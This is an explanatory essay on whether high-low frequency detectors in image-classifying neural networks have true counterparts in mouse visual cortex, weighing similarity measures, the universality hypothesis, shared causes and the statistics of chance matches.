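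In convolutional networks trained on small photographs, the match fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in both early and late layers, and whether the networks differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training photographs. Khosla and Williams also rotated the weights of AlexNet's first layer. Many of its 64 filters had been clear edge detectors, but after the rotation they lost nearly all of that resemblance, though the population measures treat the original and rotated filters as equivalent.

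Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to several kinds of brain data in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They report that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. This is the most direct evidence here that brains and networks share more than the geometry of their populations, but it concerns axes in general and doesn't show which detectors match.

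De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They gave 12 models 627 sentences, paired each target with the single model unit that matched it best on some of the sentences, and scored the match on the rest. The brain data came from people reading the same sentences in a scanner.

| Target | Randomly rotated axes | The model's own axes |
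|---|---|---|
| Units in other language models | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Brain voxels, 384 sentences | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| Brain voxels, 243 sentences | 0.052 | 0.071 |

The models' own axes scored higher than random axes for every model pair and, in the brain comparisons, for all 12 models. The effect is consistent but small. Between models, random axes reach over 90% of the score of the models' own axes, and in the brain comparisons, a correlation of 0.071 means one unit accounts for about 0.5% of a voxel's variation. De Varda and colleagues call the axes only partially canonical because the best rotation they could find beat the models' own axes on every target.

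De Varda and colleagues also tested pairs of networks before and during training. The advantage of a network's own axes was 0.003 with random weights, too small to distinguish from zero, and grew to 0.014 by the end of training, so most of the agreement is learned. Rectification can't fully explain the agreement, because they measured activity at a point where the models do not rectify each unit separately.

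The effect appears to be stronger in vision. De Varda and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Khosla's team, which found that the original axes of convolutional networks and of human perceptual cortex come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do. Comparing single detectors therefore makes more sense in vision than in language, even if many features are spread over several units.

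*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* gives less support for shared axes. It finds that different people's brains have many dimensions in common, but most can be detected only after a separate rotation for each person. Only about the ten strongest dimensions appeared at shared locations in the cortex. This may be compatible with the soft-matching results, because two people could have similarly tuned voxels in different places. Soft matching would pair those voxels, while a comparison by anatomical location would miss them. A more precise anatomical alignment might also reveal more shared locations, according to the study.

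Theorists disagree about how strict the standard for similarity should be. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which attributes privileged axes to the demands of the task, discusses whether a good model of the brain has to match it unit by unit. Such a match is probably unnecessary for predicting a brain area's total output, but the claim that both systems contain high-low frequency detectors requires a match between individual units.

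### Tests of the measures

A researcher can test a measure on a case where the right answer is known by treating one network as the brain, recording from its units, and checking whether the measure picks that network out from several candidates. *System identification of neural systems: If we got it right, would we know?* (2023) addresses this problem. For detectors, we might not know, since regression would accept system A as a perfect model of system B.

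*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes an automated search for models of a simulated zebrafish, whose circuit from the retina to the motor centres was known. The search found models with state-of-the-art accuracy on held-out data, but they failed on new kinds of stimuli because they had relied on statistical shortcuts. When the search was also given information about the circuit's structure, it could recover the mechanism. The study recommends using wiring data and unfamiliar stimuli to test models of real recordings. Ding and colleagues used unfamiliar stimuli when they showed synthesized images to the mice, but their mouse digital twins had no wiring constraints.

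*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) concludes that a very flexible measure can favour the wrong model of human judgements even with massive amounts of behavioural data. Flexibility improves the fit of every candidate model, which can hide the differences that would identify the right one.

Even a reliable measure is hard to interpret without a standard for what counts as high. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes judging models against the similarity between biological brains. If recordings from one monkey predict another's with a correlation of 0.6, a network that reaches 0.58 is close to the best that could be expected, though 0.58 might look mediocre without the comparison.

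*Representation biases* (2025) questions the use of a second brain as the standard for comparison. Two animals may score as highly similar because they share the features that dominate their responses, even if they differ in other features that matter for what they compute. A network could then score as high by matching only the dominant features. That score would show that the measure can't tell the network from a second animal, but not that the two work the same way.

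The standard for individual detectors would have to come from matching neurons between animals. The digital twins of Ding and colleagues could predict how neurons in all fourteen mice would respond to one set of images. A researcher could match neurons between mice on half of the images and score the matches on the other half, then repeat the procedure between each mouse and the units of mixed3a. The case for a shared detector would be considerably stronger if neurons with a finer variable part matched the fifteen high-low frequency detectors nearly as well as they matched neurons in other mice, and much better than they matched randomly rotated units.

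## What a match between network and brain establishes

Suppose some mouse neurons matched the fifteen high-low frequency detectors nearly as closely as they matched neurons in other mice. Many interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network compute, would count this as evidence for the universality hypothesis, a much broader claim that Olah and colleagues state in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

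This is the last of three claims in the article. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can also understand. Olah and colleagues call all three claims speculative and compare them with three claims about cells that biology textbooks attribute to Theodor Schwann in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

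"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) offered little evidence for universality and described that evidence as "anecdotal". It reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and ResNetV2-50, but could not establish whether most features recur across networks or only a few do.

The universality hypothesis is about artificial networks, and Olah and colleagues only speculate that it extends to brains. They write that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if a feature first seen in networks and unknown to biologists were later found in a brain. They add that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

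Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, appears to treat the mouse result as a success of this kind. He writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a computational mechanism discovered in AI systems was "recently rediscovered in the brains of mice". The sentence does not name the mechanism, but the high-low frequency detector fits. Amodei published the essay in October 2024, sixteen months before the mouse paper appeared in a journal. He uses the example to argue that interpretability can help neuroscience. Biological neurons communicate by spikes, and their timing and chemistry have no counterpart in artificial neurons, but he suspects these details won't matter for most of the interesting questions about circuits.

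Nobody yet knows how the mouse neurons' preference arises from their inputs, so "mechanism" is too strong a word for what anyone has found.

### From one match to a general claim

People who cite the match rarely write out the reasoning that leads from it to universality. A fair version goes like this:

1. Some network units and some neurons detect the same feature.
2. The two systems arrived at the feature independently.
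3. Researchers did not try so many comparisons that one was bound to succeed.
4. So a cause common to both systems, such as the structure of visual scenes, produced the feature in each.
5. So other features that form in networks will tend to have counterparts in brains.

Whether the network and the brain have the same feature depends on how loosely we describe it. The comparison of properties showed that both systems prefer a difference in frequency, but nobody has tested whether they tolerate the same changes. A great many detectors would fit the description "prefers finer pattern in one part of its receptive field". Most of them would not fit "responds at least twice as strongly with the fine side on the left as on the right, wherever the stripes fall". A looser description makes a match easier to find but less surprising, so there is less for a common cause to explain.

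Olah and colleagues worried about the same problem in comparisons between networks. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same photographs, because dogs have fur, but they are different features. Olah and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to characterize a feature separately in each network, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to other features. Schubert and colleagues partly met this standard for high-low frequency detectors when they found fine and coarse components in the weights of four networks.

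Researchers can't yet apply this standard's requirement about weights to the mouse, and recent work on language models makes it less clear what the result would mean. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters copy a sequence. After reading A B C D, some other material, and then A B C, the model should produce D. An automated method removed connections that made little difference until only a small circuit remained. The team ran it with tokens (words or pieces of words) from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and with a mixed control. Three runs per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

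The circuits differed from band to band, and rarer tokens gave larger ones. But connections found with one band also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. A researcher who compared only the connections, without testing them across bands, would have concluded that the models handle rare and common tokens differently. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method picks one of many circuits that do the same job.

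They also trained small networks to follow two rules that did depend on different components, and their tests detected the difference. The negative result is therefore unlikely to come from tests that can't detect any difference, although they could have missed very small effects or specialization within a component.

If this holds for vision too, a mouse circuit with a different layout could still perform the same computation as the one in InceptionV1. The evidence from the classifiers would also be stronger than it first appears, because those networks share both the responses and the layout of the weights, even though other layouts could have produced the same responses. So far, the mouse neurons share only some of the responses.

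### Whether the two systems are independent

Let $M$ be the discovery of a match and $C$ the hypothesis that a common cause, beyond anything the researchers built in, produced the feature in both systems. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(C\mid M)}{P(\text{not }C\mid M)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(M\mid C)}{P(M\mid\text{not }C)}$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a match has a probability of 0.8 if there is a common cause and 0.1 if there isn't. The match then multiplies the odds of a common cause by 8, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 89%. If a borrowed design or a shared method raises the 0.1 to 0.4, the match only doubles the odds, and the probability rises from 50% to 67%. A loss of independence therefore weakens the argument even when the match is real.

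The design of convolutional networks is the oldest connection between the two systems. Ding and colleagues note that the idea that neurons combine simpler detectors from earlier stages inspired these networks. Engineers borrowed the plan of the visual cortex, but each network learns its own weights. The plan still favours some features over others. A convolutional network filters an image, rectifies the result and filters it again, which is the scheme vision scientists had already proposed for detecting second-order boundaries.

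This scheme could produce high-low frequency detectors without learning, but they become much rarer as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a unit has one fine-pattern input and one coarse-pattern input on each side of its receptive field, and each of the four weights is equally likely to be positive or negative. A high-low frequency detector needs the fine input to be positive on one side and negative on the other, and the coarse input to have the opposite signs. Two of the 16 possible sign combinations meet this requirement, so one random unit in eight would qualify by its signs alone. With three fine and three coarse inputs on each side, there are 12 weights and 4,096 combinations, of which only two qualify, or about one in 2,000.

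Schubert and colleagues show eight strongly connected channels that follow this pattern. They chose channels with strong weights, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly, but random signs are a poor explanation for a pattern this consistent. For the mouse, only the crude pattern is known, and random wiring can produce that fairly often. Random wiring is a weaker explanation for why the finer visual pattern appears so often in the shift-tolerant part of the field and so rarely in the fixed part.

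Both studies also relied on ImageNet photographs, which is a different kind of link. In the mouse study, the photographs trained the digital twin, which was then used to synthesize images. They did not train the mouse neurons, since the mice were 6 to 17 weeks old, lived in ordinary laboratory housing, and saw the pictures during the recordings. If most boundaries in the twin's training pictures have a sharp side and a blurred side, the twin gets more training in predicting responses to that kind of boundary than to others. The neurons might also be sensitive to differences that these photographs rarely contain.

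The indirect twin for the MICrONS mouse does not remove the link, because it was also trained on responses to ImageNet photographs, although those responses were predicted. A twin trained on recorded responses to sharp, computer-generated scenes would be a better check. The recordings that confirmed the synthesized images do show that the neurons themselves have these preferences, whatever the origin of the preferences.

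The people and ideas overlap as well. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues thank Sophia Sanborn for her deep engagement with possible connections to neuroscience, and she is also an author of the mouse paper. So is Santiago Cadena, who had led the work on VGG-19 from which the mouse team adapted its methods for finding varied images and synthesizing textures. Ding and colleagues also say they named their "texture cells" by analogy with network units.

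Neuroscientists and network researchers have good reason to share ideas. Knowing about features already found in networks probably had little effect on the synthesized images, because the search that produced them does not specify a frequency boundary, but it may have had more effect on how the images were described. Someone who already knows about texture units and high-low frequency detectors is more likely to see a set of images as a fixed part beside a shifting texture, and then to check which part is finer.

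Future matches could be even less independent. Ding and colleagues hope that bipartite invariance will serve as a principle for designing computer vision systems. If engineers build it into a network and then find bipartite units there, the resemblance to the brain won't be evidence of universality.

### Camera blur and the eye of a mouse

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* mentions bokeh, the look of an out-of-focus background in a photograph, among the reasons frequency detection might be useful. Many of the photographs that activate the network units have a sharp subject in front of such a background. If the network developed these units because of lens blur, mice must have either a similar source of blur or some other reason to develop the same feature.

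Geometry gives a rough answer. When an eye or camera focuses at distance $d_0$, a point at distance $d$ spreads into a disc with an angular width, in radians, of about

$$\beta\approx A\left|\frac1d-\frac1{d_0}\right|$$

where $A$ is the width of the pupil or lens opening and all lengths are in metres. A grating loses almost all its contrast when the disc is about 1.2 times as wide as one cycle.

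Suppose a camera with an opening of 25 millimetres is focused on a bird one metre away. Each point of a distant hedge blurs into a disc about 1.4 degrees wide. If the picture covers 40 degrees, the blur removes nearly all detail in the hedge finer than about 34 cycles across the picture, while the bird's feathers stay sharp. The photograph therefore has a strong difference in frequency between the two sides of the bird's outline.

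If a mouse's pupil is 2 millimetres wide, which is on the large side, and its eye is focused far away, an object at 10 centimetres has a blur disc of about 1.1 degrees. The finest gratings that count as high-frequency in the mouse experiments have 0.17 cycles per degree, so each cycle is almost 6 degrees wide, and the blur reduces their contrast by only about 5%. At 3 centimetres, the pattern would lose a little under half its contrast. The object would have to be 1.6 centimetres from the eye for the blur to remove the pattern almost entirely.

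Defocus could therefore matter for objects right in front of a mouse's nose, especially in dim light when the pupil is wide, but it is unlikely to blur much else at the frequencies these neurons prefer. This simplified calculation ignores the eye's other optical faults, but those mostly blur near and far objects alike, so they would not create a difference between an object and its background.

A mouse can also see different spatial frequencies on the two sides of a boundary for other reasons. Some materials around it have finer textures than others, just as the brushed metal of an MP3 player differs from its screen. The same material also has a higher frequency when it is farther away. Stalks one centimetre apart have a spatial frequency of about 0.09 cycles per degree when seen from 5 centimetres and 0.17 from 10. At the edge of a near clump, the background would therefore have the finer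 pattern, the reverse of a typical photograph, where the subject is sharp and the background is blurred.

The mouse neurons seem able to use either arrangement, since in the twin the variable part followed the finer grating rather than the bird. A rule that treats any change in frequency as a sign of a boundary would be useful to a mouse even without lens blur.

The experiment can't show where the preference came from. Ding and colleagues displayed every picture on a flat monitor 15 centimetres from the mouse's eye, so the eye's focus could not make the subject sharper than its background. Any difference in sharpness within the photographs came from the camera or the scene.

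This makes it more important to train a classifier on rendered scenes with everything in focus. If high-low frequency detectors still form, differences between materials and distances are enough to produce them, and the network and the mouse could share that cause. If they don't form, the network probably learned them from lens blur, while the mouse acquired them for another reason. The match would still be real, but it would lack the shared cause that makes it interesting.

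### How many matches to expect by chance

Classifiers have many families of units, and the literature on visual neurons is enormous. Suppose a researcher compares $n$ families with that literature, and each has a probability $q$ of loosely resembling some reported neuron by chance. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one match is

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-q)^n$$

With 20 families and a 10% chance for each, the researcher should expect two accidental matches, and the probability of at least one is 0.88. The 20 and the 10% are only illustrative. Nobody knows the real value of $q$, which depends on how loosely the researcher defines a resemblance.

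Suppose that with a common cause, each family would have an 80% chance of a match. If a researcher names one family in advance and it matches, that match is eight times as probable with a common cause as without one. If the researcher reports only that at least one of twenty families matched, that result is practically certain with a common cause and 88% probable without one, a ratio of 1.14. Someone who initially gave a common cause a 50% probability should raise it to 89% in the first case and to 53% in the second.

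Reporting every comparison would recover most of the lost information. In this example, we would expect about 16 matches out of 20 if there is a common cause and two if the matches are due to chance, so the total would easily distinguish the two hypotheses. Researchers would also have to publish the families for which they looked hard and found no match, but a neuroscientist has little reason to write a paper about a network feature that no neuron seems to share.

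The match for high-low frequency detectors is more convincing than one picked out afterwards, because the prediction came first. Entezari and Bair made their prediction about animals in 2019. *Zoom In* named high-low frequency detectors as a candidate in March 2020, nearly six years before the mouse paper. It named no other family as a candidate for discovery in a brain, so the match can't fairly be dismissed as one success from a long list of guesses.

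Both predictions left almost everything else open, including the species, the number of neurons and the size of the effect. Entezari and Bair had pointed to V4, but the neurons turned up in mouse V1. If a loose match could have turned up in any of five visual areas in any of three species, with a 5% chance in each of these 15 cases, the probability of finding at least one would be 54%. The match is stronger evidence because the predictions came first, but it would be stronger still if they had been precise.

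The order of discovery matters because researchers who have already seen the recordings can choose the description that makes the resemblance look best, often without realizing it. If they make the prediction first, they have to commit to what would count as a failure, as Khosla and colleagues did with their registered analysis of food responses.

For high-low frequency detectors, a useful prediction might be that certain neurons in macaque V4 will lose at least half their response when the fine and coarse sides of an image swap places, but keep most of it when the stripes on either side shift. The experimenter could measure the network's fifteen high-low frequency units to calculate the expected drop, then publish it before recording from the monkey.

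A prediction from the brain to the network, that the network units also tolerate shifts only on the fine side, would be much easier to check. Before running the test, a researcher could publish the smallest difference in tolerance between the two sides that would count as a success.

### Which common cause

Even a close, independent and well-predicted match leaves several possible causes, and they have different consequences for other features.

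| Common cause | Where the feature should form | Where it should be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of visual scenes | systems that learn from natural scenes, for many different tasks | systems that learn from scenes without that structure |
| Need to separate objects from backgrounds | networks whose task depends on it | networks trained on the same pictures for a task that doesn't |
| Local filters followed by rectification | networks with random weights as well as trained ones | networks without local filters |
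| Photographs in both studies | classifiers and digital twins that learn from photographs | systems that learn from other images |

There is no reason to expect every shared feature to have the same cause. Oriented edges provide the best evidence that the structure of scenes leads networks and brains to develop the same features. The bottleneck experiment by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that architecture is a cause, and the comparison of 23 networks with V4 suggests that the training task is one too.

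In studying high-low frequency detectors, researchers have varied little except the network's architecture. Even the version of AlexNet trained on the Places dataset still learned to label photographs. So the detectors could come from any of the factors in the table, or from several together.

Amodei thinks that a simple training goal and a lot of data can produce very complex behaviour, and that goals and architectures are therefore more interesting to study than the details of the resulting computations. On this view, neuroscientists should ask what the brain's goal is and what its structure makes easy to learn. The suggestion is sensible, but the match gives it little support. InceptionV1 was trained to sort photographs into categories, many of them dog breeds, a task mice don't face. If the network and the mouse brain ended up with the same detector, either their goals have something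 in common, such as the need to find objects, or the goal matters less than the images.

To find out, someone would have to train networks with the same architecture on the same photographs for different tasks, such as labeling objects, judging the overall brightness of a scene, and predicting missing patches. Judging brightness doesn't require finding objects, so if that network developed high-low frequency detectors anyway, the need to separate objects from backgrounds would be a poor explanation for them. An untrained copy would show how many apparent detectors come from the architecture alone.

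### Whether other features will carry over

The final step of the argument is to generalize from one feature to many. How much one match should make us expect others depends on how researchers came to report it.

Let $p$ be the fraction of network features with a true counterpart in a brain, and suppose we begin with no idea what $p$ is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average estimate is 0.5. If someone picks one feature at random and finds a counterpart, larger values of $p$ become more likely in proportion to $p$, and the average rises to

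$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp}=\frac{1/3}{1/2}=0.67$$

If someone instead checks twenty features and tells us only that at least one had a counterpart, the weight on each value is $1-(1-p)^{20}$, and the average becomes

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,[1-(1-p)^{20}]\,dp}{\int_0^1 [1-(1-p)^{20}]\,dp}=\frac{1/2-1/462}{1-1/21}\approx0.52$$

The same discovery raises the estimate by 17 percentage points in one case and by 2 in the other. The high-low frequency detector falls between the two cases. People had named it in advance, but because it already looked like something a brain might use, so the choice was not random.

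The calculation also treats all features alike, but success in matching early features is a poor guide to late ones. All the recurring features in *Zoom In* are low-level. A detector for a change of texture could be useful to almost any animal that sees. InceptionV1 also has detectors for dogs' heads facing left and dogs' heads facing right, partly because its labels include more than a hundred breeds, and a mouse learns to see without such labels.

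There is also evidence that networks and brains differ. In Muzellec and Kar's tests, recordings from monkeys predicted many features of image networks poorly. Olah and colleagues mention sceptical papers arguing that networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns that people can't perceive. If that is right, some important network features may have no counterpart in any brain. Olah and colleagues reply that many of these papers are more careful than retellings of them suggest, and that the debate lacks clear terms for distinguishing an object detector from a detector for a texture that happens to correlate with the object. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that networks and brains share the features.

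Most later tests of universality compare artificial networks with one another. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite studies that found consistent circuits for the same task in language models of different sizes, related circuits for grammatical agreement in different languages, and similar attention heads in different families of models. These results support the original hypothesis, though many of the studies measure similarity by overlap in the connections. The results are not direct evidence about brains, because all the networks are transformers that learn to predict text.

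Olah and colleagues suggest that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new network. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. The paper also considers an intermediate case, in which some findings transfer and others don't. This case fits the evidence so far best, since edges recur almost everywhere, curves and frequency boundaries recur in many classifiers, and the evidence for anything more complex is patchy.

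Their research does not depend on the answer, because a circuit in InceptionV1 is the same whether or not a mouse has one like it.

### Trust in an interpretation

Olah and colleagues list seven ways to test a claim about what a unit detects, such as the claim that unit 136 of mixed3a detects a change of frequency. They use curve detectors as their example. A researcher can synthesize images that excite the unit, collect photographs that excite it, and show it drawings made for the test. Rotating a photograph should shift the response from one unit in the family to the next. The incoming weights should implement a sensible algorithm, the later units that receive the signal should use it, and a circuit with handwritten weights should behave like the learned one.

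They think all seven tests will work for high-low frequency detectors with some adaptation. Schubert and colleagues ran versions of most of them, but they don't report a handwritten circuit. None of the tests requires brain data, though several came from neuroscience.

A matching neuron can't replace these tests. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuroscientist found neurons that respond to cats' faces and compared them with this unit using only pictures of animals, the match might be excellent, but it would support the wrong interpretation, that the unit detects only cats, because none of the pictures would show a car. A claim about what a unit detects also implies what it doesn't respond to, and a match covers only the images shown to both systems.

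Researchers who sort hundreds of units by eye may see patterns that are mostly imagined. Ding and colleagues measured the frequency difference numerically in the mouse and got a similar description, which makes that mistake less likely and gives some reassurance that the category is natural. The reassurance would be stronger if both groups had not relied on synthesized images, since a bias in that method could affect both results. However, simulated cells in the mouse study showed hardly any frequency difference, which suggests that the bias is small.

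The network mostly provides evidence about the mouse, rather than the reverse. In the network, high-low frequency detectors can feed into boundary detectors. This makes it more plausible that the mouse neurons play a similar role, and it suggests what to look for in the cells that receive their signals. Experiments on artificial networks can help in this way, and Amodei points out that they are much easier than experiments on animals.

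Tests inside the network can also mislead. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of checking whether a circuit is sufficient for a task. One keeps only the connections that the search selected, while the other keeps every connection leaving the selected components. Keeping every connection raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore seem to explain a behaviour that depends largely on connections the explanation leaves out.

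Olah and colleagues suggest that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights, which is a demanding standard. Reversing the signs of a high-low frequency detector's weights from the previous layer should make it prefer the mirror image of its usual pattern. Setting the output of all fifteen detectors to zero should make unit 345 of mixed3b respond less to boundaries between fine and coarse texture, but about as strongly as before to edges in brightness. Both experiments need only a copy of InceptionV1 and a set of test images. If the predictions failed, the interpretation would be doubtful, however many mouse neurons resembled the units.
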